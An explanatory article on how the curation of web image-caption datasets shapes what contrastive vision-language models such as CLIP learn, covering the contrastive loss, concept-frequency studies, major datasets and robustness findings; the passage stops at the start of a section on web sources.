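# How the curation of web image-caption data shapes what multimodal models learn

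## Contrastive training and where its image-caption pairs come from

Contrastive image-text models are neural networks that learn to recognise things in pictures by matching each picture to the words that accompany it, usually on a web page. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Older image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from photographs that people had labelled by hand. ImageNet, the standard collection of this kind, has 1.2 million photographs. CLIP's training set has 400 million pictures with captions and no category labels. The things such a model can recognise, and the visual cues it uses to recognise them, therefore depend on which pictures its makers collected and what text came with them.

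Developers rarely train on raw web data. They choose where to look for pairs, discard many of them, reduce the share of the most common subjects and sometimes rewrite the captions. This process is called curation, and its effect is large. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the same small model for the same number of steps on different sets of 400 million web pairs. The model correctly labelled 57.4% of ImageNet's test photographs after training on unselected English pairs, and 65.5% after training on pairs that the researchers had selected and balanced by subject.

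### The contrastive loss

A contrastive model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. During training, the program computes the embeddings for a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption, which gives an $N \times N$ matrix of similarities. The $N$ cells on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each matrix had more than a billion cells.

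Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th image in the batch and $t_i$ its caption, $f$ the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. The program scales every embedding to length one and takes the dot product:

$$u_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x_i) \rVert}, \qquad v_j = \frac{g(t_j)}{\lVert g(t_j) \rVert}, \qquad s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$$

The number $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and lies between −1 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

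$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}} \right)$$

The left fraction, computed along a row of the matrix, is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions. The right fraction, computed down a column, is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, and the loss is usually called symmetric cross-entropy because the formula averages over both directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply differences in similarity become differences in probability, with smaller values making the probabilities sharper. In CLIP, training adjusts $\tau$ along with the encoders.

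The derivative of the loss shows where the pressure falls. Write $p_{ij}$ for the row probability of caption $j$ given image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ for the column probability of image $i$ given caption $j$. For any mismatched cell,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij} + q_{ij}}{2N\tau}$$

A mismatched image-caption pair has almost no effect on the next training step if the model already gives it a probability near zero. The encoders change mostly in response to images and captions they still confuse, and a batch can include these only if the dataset does.

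Many newer encoders use a variant of CLIP called SigLIP. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains that SigLIP replaces CLIP's competition among captions with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-text pair independently as matched or mismatched. Like CLIP, SigLIP trains on both true and mismatched pairs.

### A batch of three

Take three photographs: a husky on snow with the caption "husky", a beagle on a lawn with the caption "beagle", and a tabby cat on a brown sofa with the caption "tabby cat". Suppose that the encoders give each true pair a similarity of 0.5 and each mismatch 0.3, and that $\tau = 0.1$. Dividing by the temperature gives 5 and 3. For the husky photograph, the probability of the right caption is

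$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + e^{3} + e^{3}} = \frac{148.4}{188.6} \approx 0.79$$

Every row and column has the same numbers, so $L = -\log 0.79 \approx 0.24$. Encoders that could not tell the pairs apart would give each caption a probability of one third, which makes the loss 1.10.

The loss depends only on the similarities, not on which features of the pictures produced them. The image encoder may have used the animals' muzzles and coats. It may also have used the ground, which is white in one picture, green in another and brown in the last, while the text encoder learned to place the word "husky" near white ground. Both solutions have a loss of 0.24, so training does not favor either. If each photograph contained a printed label, a model that matched the letters and ignored the animals would do just as well.

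Now replace the beagle on the lawn with a beagle on snow. Encoders that go by the animal produce the same matrix as before, and their loss stays at 0.24. Encoders that go by the ground give both snow pictures the same embedding, so the top two rows become identical:

| Image | "husky" | "beagle" | "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Beagle on snow | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
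| Tabby cat on sofa | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The beagle photograph's own caption now gets a probability of only 0.11. The cross-entropy averages 0.91 over the rows. Over the columns it averages 0.70, because the caption "husky" fits two pictures equally well and the caption "beagle" fits no picture better than any other. The loss is 0.80, more than three times that of the encoders that rely on the animal, so training will push towards features that separate the two dogs. Here a single photograph made the difference, but in a real dataset the outcome depends on how many pairs show beagles on snow and huskies off it.

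Captions also limit what the model can learn. If both dogs had been captioned "dog", no encoder could have given either photograph's true caption a probability above one half, because the other dog's caption would be identical. The loss would then not reward the model for telling the breeds apart, however clear the pictures were.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained contrastive model can sort images into categories for which it had no specific training, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes down the candidate class names and puts each into a short sentence, such as "a photo of a husky". The text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$, one for each of the $K$ classes, and the image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $u$. The answer is the class whose text lies closest:

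$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k} \; u \cdot v_k$$

A user who wants other categories only has to write other sentences.

Prompting a model with a concept's name works only if that name occurs in the training captions. If thousands of photographs of a gate valve have captions that give only part numbers, the image encoder may well learn to group the pictures together, but training never pairs them with the words "gate valve", so a prompt with those words will miss them. To use what the encoder has learned, someone would have to label examples and fit a small classifier, called a linear probe, to the embeddings. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing training datasets, found that zero-shot tests and linear probes rank models almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But that agreement is between scores averaged over many tasks, which can easily hide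 a failure on one concept that the captions never name.

Xu and colleagues searched English web captions for 500,000 terms from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. They found 1.6 billion matching image-caption pairs, but 114,000 of the terms appeared in no caption. They concluded that the training data very likely lacks certain visual concepts. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a thing can appear under another name, and many of the terms don't refer to anything visible.

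A class name can also appear in the captions and still mislead the model because it has more than one meaning. Radford and colleagues point to "crane", which in ImageNet names both a bird and a building machine, and to "boxer", which is a breed of dog in one test set and an athlete in most captions. A fuller prompt, such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", fixes some of these cases. CLIP was also weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects. Ordinary web captions rarely state such details, but we can't tell from low accuracy alone whether the problem lay in the captions, the images or the encoder.

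### Where the encoders are used in 2026

Besides labelling pictures, these encoders are used for image search and for guiding captioning and text-to-image systems (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024). Many chat models that accept pictures also have a contrastive image encoder at the front. In the usual design, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder turns the picture into a sequence of embeddings, and a connecting step lets the language model use them as it produces text. In Google's Gemma 3, a SigLIP encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches, pooling reduces these to 256 vectors, and a linear projection fits them to the language model (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from released SigLIP 2 weights (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), while *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes an encoder trained contrastively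 on about 300 million pairs, some of them from the CC12M and LAION collections. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 image encoders with three small language models, and the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families ranked highest. Separate contrastive training is no longer universal, however. Kimi K3's image encoder is trained from scratch together with the language model, and Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that this works as well as using a pretrained encoder when total compute is equal. Models with no image encoder did worse in their tests, but Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, predict by extrapolation that such models catch up at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. All these designs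 still need image-caption pairs, and Brown and colleagues trained all their models on images from the MetaCLIP collection, with captions that another model had rewritten.

### From a web page to a dataset row

The code of an online shop's page for a red kettle contains the photograph's address and a short description called alt-text, which *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) defines as text to display when an image fails to load. Screen readers also read it aloud for blind visitors. Shop owners do not write alt-text to train models, so it may be "red enamel kettle with wooden handle", "IMG_2041" or "free shipping". Radford and colleagues found the same problem in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo site Flickr. After they kept only the photographs with a title or description in natural English, 15 million remained.

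Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, copies the shop's page in one of its periodic snapshots. Most open image-caption datasets start from this archive, and Gadre and colleagues document each step for CommonPool, the pool behind the DataComp benchmark. They extracted every image address with a non-empty alt-text from all snapshots between 2014 and 2022 and removed duplicates, which left about 88 billion candidates. They tried to download about 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion pairs. They then used automatic checks to remove sexually explicit, obscene or threatening content, about 19% of the pairs, which left 13.6 billion. Next they removed near-copies of the benchmark's test images, which would have inflated the scores, and 13.1 billion pairs remained. They drew 12.8 billion of these at random and blurred the faces that a detector found.

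Gadre and colleagues published their dataset as a table. Each row holds the link to an image, its alt-text, its original resolution, the embeddings that a CLIP model computed for the image and text, and the similarity between those embeddings, but not the image itself. The datasets of LAION, a German non-profit organisation, also consist of links and text. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset has to download the images, and some may no longer be online. Two teams that start from the same list in different years will therefore train on somewhat different images. A link can also start to serve a different image, by accident or because someone wants to tamper with future models, so Gadre and colleagues added a hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

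### Pool, training set and the points where curation acts

CommonPool is a candidate pool of image-caption pairs from which a developer selects a training set. The developer is constrained by the size of the pool and the amount of compute, but can freely choose the size of the training set. Gadre and colleagues therefore argue that it is a mistake to compare datasets by training set size alone, as reports often do. If training is limited to 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, a model can pass twice over a set of 6.4 billion pairs or four times over a stricter selection of 3.2 billion. Stricter selection often improved results in their experiments. At the largest scale, the best selection raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over training once on the entire pool.

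CommonPool reflects several selection decisions, even though its makers call it uncurated. An image-caption pair entered the pool only if Common Crawl had copied the page, the alt-text was not empty, the link still worked and the safety checks flagged nothing. Photographs without alt-text were therefore excluded, whatever they showed.

Curation can change the batch with the two dogs at four points: the choice of source, filtering, balancing and captioning. The source determines whether any pairs show beagles on snow, and an archive of shop pages will have fewer than a site for hobby photographers. Filtering drops pairs by a rule or by a model's score, so pairs showing beagles on snow are removed if, for instance, their CLIP scores fall below a threshold. Balancing changes how often a subject appears. OpenAI, for example, searched for pairs with 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 for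 each. The caption determines what the loss can reward. Replacing "IMG_2041" with a machine-written "a dog standing in snow" makes the pair usable, but the loss can't reward recognizing the breed because the new caption doesn't name it.

### The main datasets

The datasets below recur throughout the research. Sizes are in image-caption pairs, and "links" means outsiders can get the image URLs and captions but have to download the images themselves.

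| Dataset | Size | Source | Selection rule | Open to inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | Public internet sources, not named | Search queries with a cap on each | No |
| CC3M | About 3 million | Web alt-text | Strict filters; proper names replaced by general terms | Yes, links |
| CC12M | About 12 million | Web alt-text | Looser version of the CC3M filters | Yes, links |
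| YFCC15M | 15 million | Flickr | Title or description in natural English | Yes |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | Common Crawl | CLIP score | Released as links |
| LAION-5B | 5.8 billion | Common Crawl | CLIP score | Withdrawn in 2023; cleaned version on request |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Common Crawl | Safety checks and removal of test images | Yes, links |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | CommonPool | CLIP score and a filter on image embeddings | Yes, links |
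| MetaCLIP | 400 million; later 1 and 2.5 billion | Common Crawl | Match with a list of terms, then balancing | Code and counts per term |
| WebLI (Google) | About 10 billion images | Public web, many languages | Removal of test images; some models use only the best-matching pairs | No |

Dataset size alone explains little of how well the resulting models perform. Gadre and colleagues list CLIP models that share one architecture and each saw 13 billion examples in training. The model trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, is almost six times as large as LAION-400M, but the model trained on it reached only 73.1%. OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave 75.5%, and DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B and comes from the same archive, gave 79.2%. ImageNet is a single, narrow benchmark, and these figures do not show which concepts the models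 learned better or worse.

Image-caption datasets also differ in how open they are. Outsiders can search CommonPool's captions, but they can view only images whose links still work. LAION took LAION-5B offline after an audit found links to suspected child abuse images. It announced a cleaned version with 5,526,641,167 pairs in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), and researchers must state their affiliation to get access. For MetaCLIP, Xu and colleagues published the selection code and the number of matches for every term, so anyone can look up how often "beagle" occurs without having the images. OpenAI has released neither its pairs nor its list of queries. *Recommendation with Generative Models* describes those pairs as alt-text, but OpenAI's own paper mentions only publicly available sources on the internet.

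The closed dataset still influenced the open ones. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that LAION used OpenAI's released CLIP models to filter the two billion pairs of LAION-2B. LAION kept a pair only if a model trained on OpenAI's undisclosed data rated the image and caption as a match.

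## How often a concept appears and how well it is learned

Curation changes how many training pairs show each concept, so predicting its effect on a model requires knowing how accuracy depends on the number of examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this for 4,029 concepts. They took class names from 17 classification tests, and nouns from the captions and prompts of 2 retrieval tests and 8 image-generation tests. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training datasets (CC3M, CC12M, YFCC15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics) and compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image generators trained on that data.

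### Counting a concept

The researchers reduced each word in the captions to its dictionary form, so that "beagles" counts as "beagle", and built an index of which captions contain each word. For a name of several words, they used the index to count the captions that contain every word in the name. Word order did not matter, so the caption "a snake on the road at night" counts towards "night snake", a species in ImageNet.

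For images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures with the things in them. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and counted a picture only if RAM++ scored the concept at 0.7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold misses some pictures that show the concept, but lower thresholds let in more that don't. A later paper, *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2025), found that RAM++'s confidence can be miscalibrated when the list of concepts is very diverse, and added an object detector to check its tags.

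The main count combines the two searches and includes only pairs in which the concept appears in both the caption and the image. A photograph of a beagle captioned "beagle puppy" counts, but the same photograph captioned "our new family member" does not, and neither does a picture of a dog bowl captioned "beagle gift".

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts appear using only the captions. For LAION-400M, this meant downloading about 60 gigabytes of text instead of 10 terabytes of images. They asked ChatGPT for other names of each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger", and collected every caption containing any of the names. They then used the language model Llama 2 to remove captions about something else, such as tiger sharks or Tiger Woods. This method handles synonyms and double meanings better than a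 word index does, but it misses anything an image shows that its caption doesn't mention.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted concepts by matching class names and their synonyms with simple rules. Their counts correlated strongly with those of Parashar and colleagues on most test sets, but not on a set of textures with ambiguous names. So although any single count may be quite inaccurate, the methods largely identify the same concepts as rare.

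### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency, averaged the accuracy within each group and plotted the averages against the logarithm of frequency. The points lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy, in percent, for a concept with a single training pair, and $b$ is how many percentage points it rises each time the frequency grows tenfold.

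Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 10, and that the concept is a gate valve:

| Training pairs showing a gate valve | Predicted accuracy | Pairs added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | |
| 100 | 30% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |

Each row adds ten points and requires ten times as many new pairs as the row before. Doubling the number of pairs adds only $10 \log_{10} 2 \approx 3$ points, whatever the starting number. Solving the equation for frequency gives $10^{(\text{accuracy} - a)/b}$, so the number of pairs required grows exponentially with the target accuracy. The phrase "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this growth.

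Under this formula, one more pair raises a concept's accuracy by about $b/(2.3 \times \text{frequency})$ points, which is a hundred times more for a concept with 100 pairs than for one with 10,000. If a developer with a fixed budget dropped 900 of the 100,000 pairs for a common concept and added 900 to the 100 pairs for gate valves, accuracy would fall by 0.04 points on the common concept and rise by 10 on gate valves. This holds only if frequency causes the accuracy, which a fitted line can't establish.

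The real averages are less regular than the example. These are the figures that Udandarao and colleagues give for one image encoder, a mid-sized vision transformer called ViT-B/16, after training on four datasets:

| Training data | 0 pairs found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
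| YFCC15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rises with frequency in every row, but frequency explains little of the difference between rows. The LAION-400M model did better on concepts with at most ten matched pairs than the CC3M model did on concepts with thousands. A concept's count therefore predicts accuracy only relative to other concepts in the same dataset. The size and variety of the rest of the data and the length of training matter at least as much, so the paper's subtitle, in which concept frequency "determines" performance, is too strong.

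The column for zero pairs covers concepts that Udandarao and colleagues left out of their main plots because the count misses many real examples. They report that the trend survives when these concepts are included. They also write that accuracy is significantly lower on these concepts than on the rest, which is true for the small datasets. On LAION-400M, however, two of the three models did slightly better on concepts with no matched pairs than on concepts with one to ten. Either the count missed enough examples to make the two groups much alike, or the models recognised the concepts from related material. In both cases, we can learn little from the lowest counts at this scale.

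The upward trend held for both classification and retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse). It also held with three ways of wording the prompt, with two variants of the CLIP training objective, and when concepts were counted in captions alone or images alone. The curves for CC3M and CC12M dip among concepts with more than 10,000 pairs. Many of these concepts have names with several meanings, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", or are broad categories whose pictures vary widely.

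The evidence from image generators is weaker. The main measure was an automatic aesthetic score, which rates how attractive a picture is, not whether it matches the prompt. Existing human ratings showed inconsistent trends. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small study in which Stable Diffusion generated portraits of 360 named people and six volunteers compared them with photographs. The likeness improved roughly in line with the logarithm of the name's frequency in the training captions.

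### Two controls

A common concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could by itself explain why accuracy rises with frequency. To check, the researchers tested a model trained on LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, after the 50 million pairs most similar to test images had been removed. Removing these pairs lowered accuracy substantially, but accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the remaining 150 million.

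They also found the trend in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions whose mix of concepts differs from that of the web. This bears on a more serious objection, that concepts rare on the web happen to be harder to learn, because the designers of a synthetic dataset influence which concepts are common. But text-to-image generators also learn from image-caption pairs from the web and tend to draw rare things badly, so a concept's rarity on the web could still lower the quality of its synthetic examples.

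### Misaligned pairs and a shared tail

Searching captions and images separately also let Udandarao and colleagues estimate how often the two disagree. They called a pair misaligned if the concepts found in the image and the concepts found in the caption had none in common. To verify the estimates, they judged 200 random pairs by hand from each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Misaligned, automatic estimate | Misaligned, judged by hand |
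|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance in samples of 200. YFCC15M has the highest share of misaligned pairs because Flickr users often write about the occasion rather than what the picture shows. LAION-400M probably has the lowest because LAION had already dropped pairs with low CLIP scores, though 5.3% of it is still 22 million pairs. The contrastive loss treats a misaligned pair as a true match, so it pushes the embedding of a beagle photograph towards whatever text came with it.

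In all the datasets, a few concepts are very common, while over two thirds of concepts have almost negligible counts relative to the dataset's size. The same concepts tend to be common across datasets, even though the datasets differ greatly in size and selection rules. The correlation of concept frequencies between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.63 (CC3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC12M and YFCC15M). Wen and colleagues also found strong correlations between large web datasets. The correlations were weaker for MetaCLIP, which they think may be due to its balancing step.

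These correlations explain why Parashar and colleagues could use counts from LAION to predict which concepts OpenAI's CLIP would get wrong, even though CLIP's training data is undisclosed. They also suggest that when a developer switches from one broad web source to another, mostly the same concepts will be rare.

### Let It Wag

To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag, a set of 130,000 images of 290 such concepts. Many are animal species or aircraft models, such as the tropical kingbird and the Airbus A310, and others are objects such as letter openers. The median concept had a count of 97.5. They collected images posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand.

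All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on Let It Wag than on ImageNet. They describe the drop as up to 20 percentage points, but their full results show that 26 of the 40 models fell by more than that. The smallest drop was 11.5 points and the largest 36.8. The models below all use the same large image encoder, ViT-L/14:

| Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 75.5% | 45.3% |
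| LAION-400M | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| LAION-2B | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 76.2% | 52.8% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 79.2% | 57.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 63.0% |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model recognizes rare concepts. Models trained on DataComp-1B and the larger MetaCLIP set had the same accuracy on ImageNet, but differed by more than five points on Let It Wag, a test of rare concepts. A model trained on OpenAI's data did better than one trained on LAION-400M on ImageNet and slightly worse on Let It Wag. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers chose the concepts largely by their counts in LAION-400M, and some may be less rare in the other datasets.

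Larger models narrowed the accuracy gap between ImageNet and the rare concepts in Let It Wag. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on Let It Wag. These models had different training data, but the pattern also holds among models trained on LAION-2B alone. From the smallest of those to the largest, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 41.8% to 63.5% on Let It Wag. A larger model evidently learns more from the same few image-caption pairs. Still, the slope overstates how much rare concepts in particular gain, because a model that is already good at ImageNet has fewer errors left to correct there. Across the LAION-2B models, the error rate fell by 40% on ImageNet and 37% on Let It Wag.

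### Rarity, difficulty and names

The log-linear relation describes averages, which can make a weak relation look strong. Suppose concepts are divided by frequency into four equally large groups with average accuracies of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and that accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 30 points. The averages lie on a line, but across individual concepts the correlation between group and accuracy is only about 0.35, and frequency accounts for about an eighth of the variation. A spread this large is realistic. Wen and colleagues list a CLIP model's accuracy on the 29 ImageNet classes that their search found fewer than ten times in YFCC15M. The standard deviation is 29 points, and 12 of the classes reach at least 50%.

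Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used individual examples from two retrieval tests instead of averaging over groups. They computed the geometric mean of the frequencies of the objects in each example and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model would retrieve the right match. Success rose with frequency for every model, in a roughly straight line that flattened where the best models were already close to perfect. This resolves the objection about averaging, at least for retrieval. But it is not an independent replication, since three of the researchers had worked on the original paper and the team used the same counting method.

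Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to their frequency. In the list from Wen and colleagues, the search found one caption each for "potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever", but the model got 72% of the potter's wheels right and 6% of the retrievers. Hardly anything else in ImageNet looks like a potter's wheel, whereas the retriever resembles many other dogs in it. Because specialised names for look-alike species are also less common on the web than names of everyday objects, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to Let It Wag reflects both the rarity of the concepts and the difficulty of telling them apart.

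A fairer comparison is between common and rare classes of the same kind. Parashar and colleagues divided the classes in each of nine test sets into a tail, the 20% with the fewest captions, and a head, the other 80%. A model trained on LAION-400M was 69.1% accurate on common birds and 40.1% on rare ones. The corresponding figures were 70.0% and 50.6% for flowers, and 81.1% and 72.9% for cars. For food, accuracy was slightly lower on common dishes (80.4%) than on rare ones (82.5%). The gap between head and tail averaged 13.2 points across the nine sets. It shrank to 10.2 points with LAION-2B as the training data, because accuracy rose twice as much on the tail as on the head. Rare birds might still resemble one another more than common birds do, but this comparison removes much of the difference in difficulty, and most of the frequency effect remains.

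Class names are another confounding factor, but they can be changed without retraining. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name in the prompt with its most frequent synonym in the captions. "Cash machine", for example, became "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. Average accuracy over eight test sets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, and accuracy on flowers rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. The model had evidently learned to recognise many of these things under another name. The more common names reduced the gap between head and tail from 13.2 points to 10.9, so unfamiliar names explain perhaps a sixth of it. Neither better names nor more examples will teach a model to separate classes that overlap, such as "dotted" and "polka-dotted" in the texture set.

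### Why contrastive training copes with imbalance

Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how often the class appears in the training data than an ordinary supervised classifier's does, and they set out to explain why. For a controlled comparison, they trained both kinds of model with the same image encoder on about 450,000 ImageNet photographs whose original Flickr captions were available.

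Their main explanation is that CLIP is never trained to distinguish all the classes at once. A supervised classifier stores one list of numbers for each of the 1,000 classes and compares every photograph with all of them. A class with ten photographs is the right answer ten times in each pass through the data and the wrong one about 450,000 times, so training mostly pushes its list of numbers away from those of the images. In contrastive training, a caption is compared only with the images in its own batch, so the ratio of right to wrong answers is the same for a rare concept as for a common one.

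To test the explanation, the researchers made the supervised classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step. Its bias towards frequent classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best overall. More descriptive captions and more data, including pairs that showed none of the tested classes, made CLIP more robust still. This may partly explain why the LAION-400M model did so well on concepts with few matched pairs.

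The protection has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut the rarest classes to one photograph or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them as well. It did much better with a frozen text encoder from a CLIP model trained on web data, which had already learned what the class names mean. In larger models, too, the rarest classes did worse on average, although many individual classes did well. Small models, trained on 12 to 15 million pairs, could hardly separate their worst classes from anything else, whereas large models, trained on 400 million or more, confused theirs only with a few close neighbours.

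Batch arithmetic suggests why models still have trouble telling similar concepts apart. If two similar snake species each appear in 100 of 400 million pairs, and each batch holds 32,768 pairs, then each species appears in roughly one batch in 120, and both appear together in about one in 15,000. Over a training run of 12.8 billion examples, the loss directly compares the two snakes in only about 26 batches. If each species had 10,000 pairs, they would appear together in about 120,000 batches. *SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about rare combinations of words, which seldom appear together in a batch unless the batch is extremely large. The logarithm in the formula does not follow from any of this, and Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the relation takes that form.

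### Changing the frequencies

The most direct way to test whether frequency matters is to change it and retrain. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale by training two CLIP models on equally large samples of web images from LAION. One sample had the web's extreme class imbalance, and the other had the milder imbalance of their Flickr data. The model trained on the more imbalanced sample had results that depended more on class frequency.

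Ghosh and colleagues changed how often concepts appeared during training. From each random draw of 20,480 pairs, they selected 4,096 in which no concept exceeded a set limit, which gave rare concepts a larger share of each batch. The resulting models did better on standard classification tests and on Let It Wag than models trained on the same number of examples in random batches. Because the difficulty and names of the test concepts stayed the same, this comparison is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. However, the selection may also favour pictures whose contents the tagging models can identify easily, so frequency may not explain the whole improvement. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, also shift training towards rarer data, by sampling more from small clusters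 of similar data and less from large ones.

Even an accurate count of how often a concept appears doesn't show which other concepts appear with it. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between synthetic images with the least usual pairings of concepts and those with the most usual.

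## Choosing sources and rewriting captions

A developer can give a rare concept a larger share of the training batches only if the source contains some pairs that show it. The source also limits the styles in which a concept appears. For example, a site for hobby photographers supplies photographs of beagles, while a site for illustrators supplies drawings of them. Researchers studied style first because CLIP recognised sketches and paintings far better than earlier models, and nobody knew why.

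### Data, language or loss

Several test sets show ImageNet's classes in a changed form. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ObjectNet has objects at odd angles on odd backgrounds, and ImageNetV2 has new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals. Even on ImageNetV2, the accuracy of most models trained on ImageNet drops by about 12 percentage points, while that of OpenAI's CLIP models drops by 6. CLIP differed from those models in many ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

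A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the changed images too, so they measured what is left after accounting for this. The measure is called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ImageNet-trained models. It gives the typical accuracy on the changed images for each level of ImageNet accuracy. If models with 68% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 14% on sketches, a new model that gets 68% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 31 points.

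Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same curve. To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's models. Starting CLIP's training from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

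They then turned to YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr image-text pairs on which CLIP does become more robust. CLIP reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the changed test sets. Their alternative, which used no language model, learned first from the images alone and then from the 1.7 million images that had exactly one ImageNet class name in the title or description. It reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Over a hundred variations of the prompts made no real difference, and neither did applying contrastive losses to ImageNet's images without text.

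That left only the kind of images as the cause. The results were consistent across the experiments, although these models were much weaker than OpenAI's, and the one trained on ImageNet photographs with Flickr text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. The experiments do not identify which property of the images matters. Language still helps indirectly, because captions let developers use a wide range of images that nobody has labelled.

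### Six web sources

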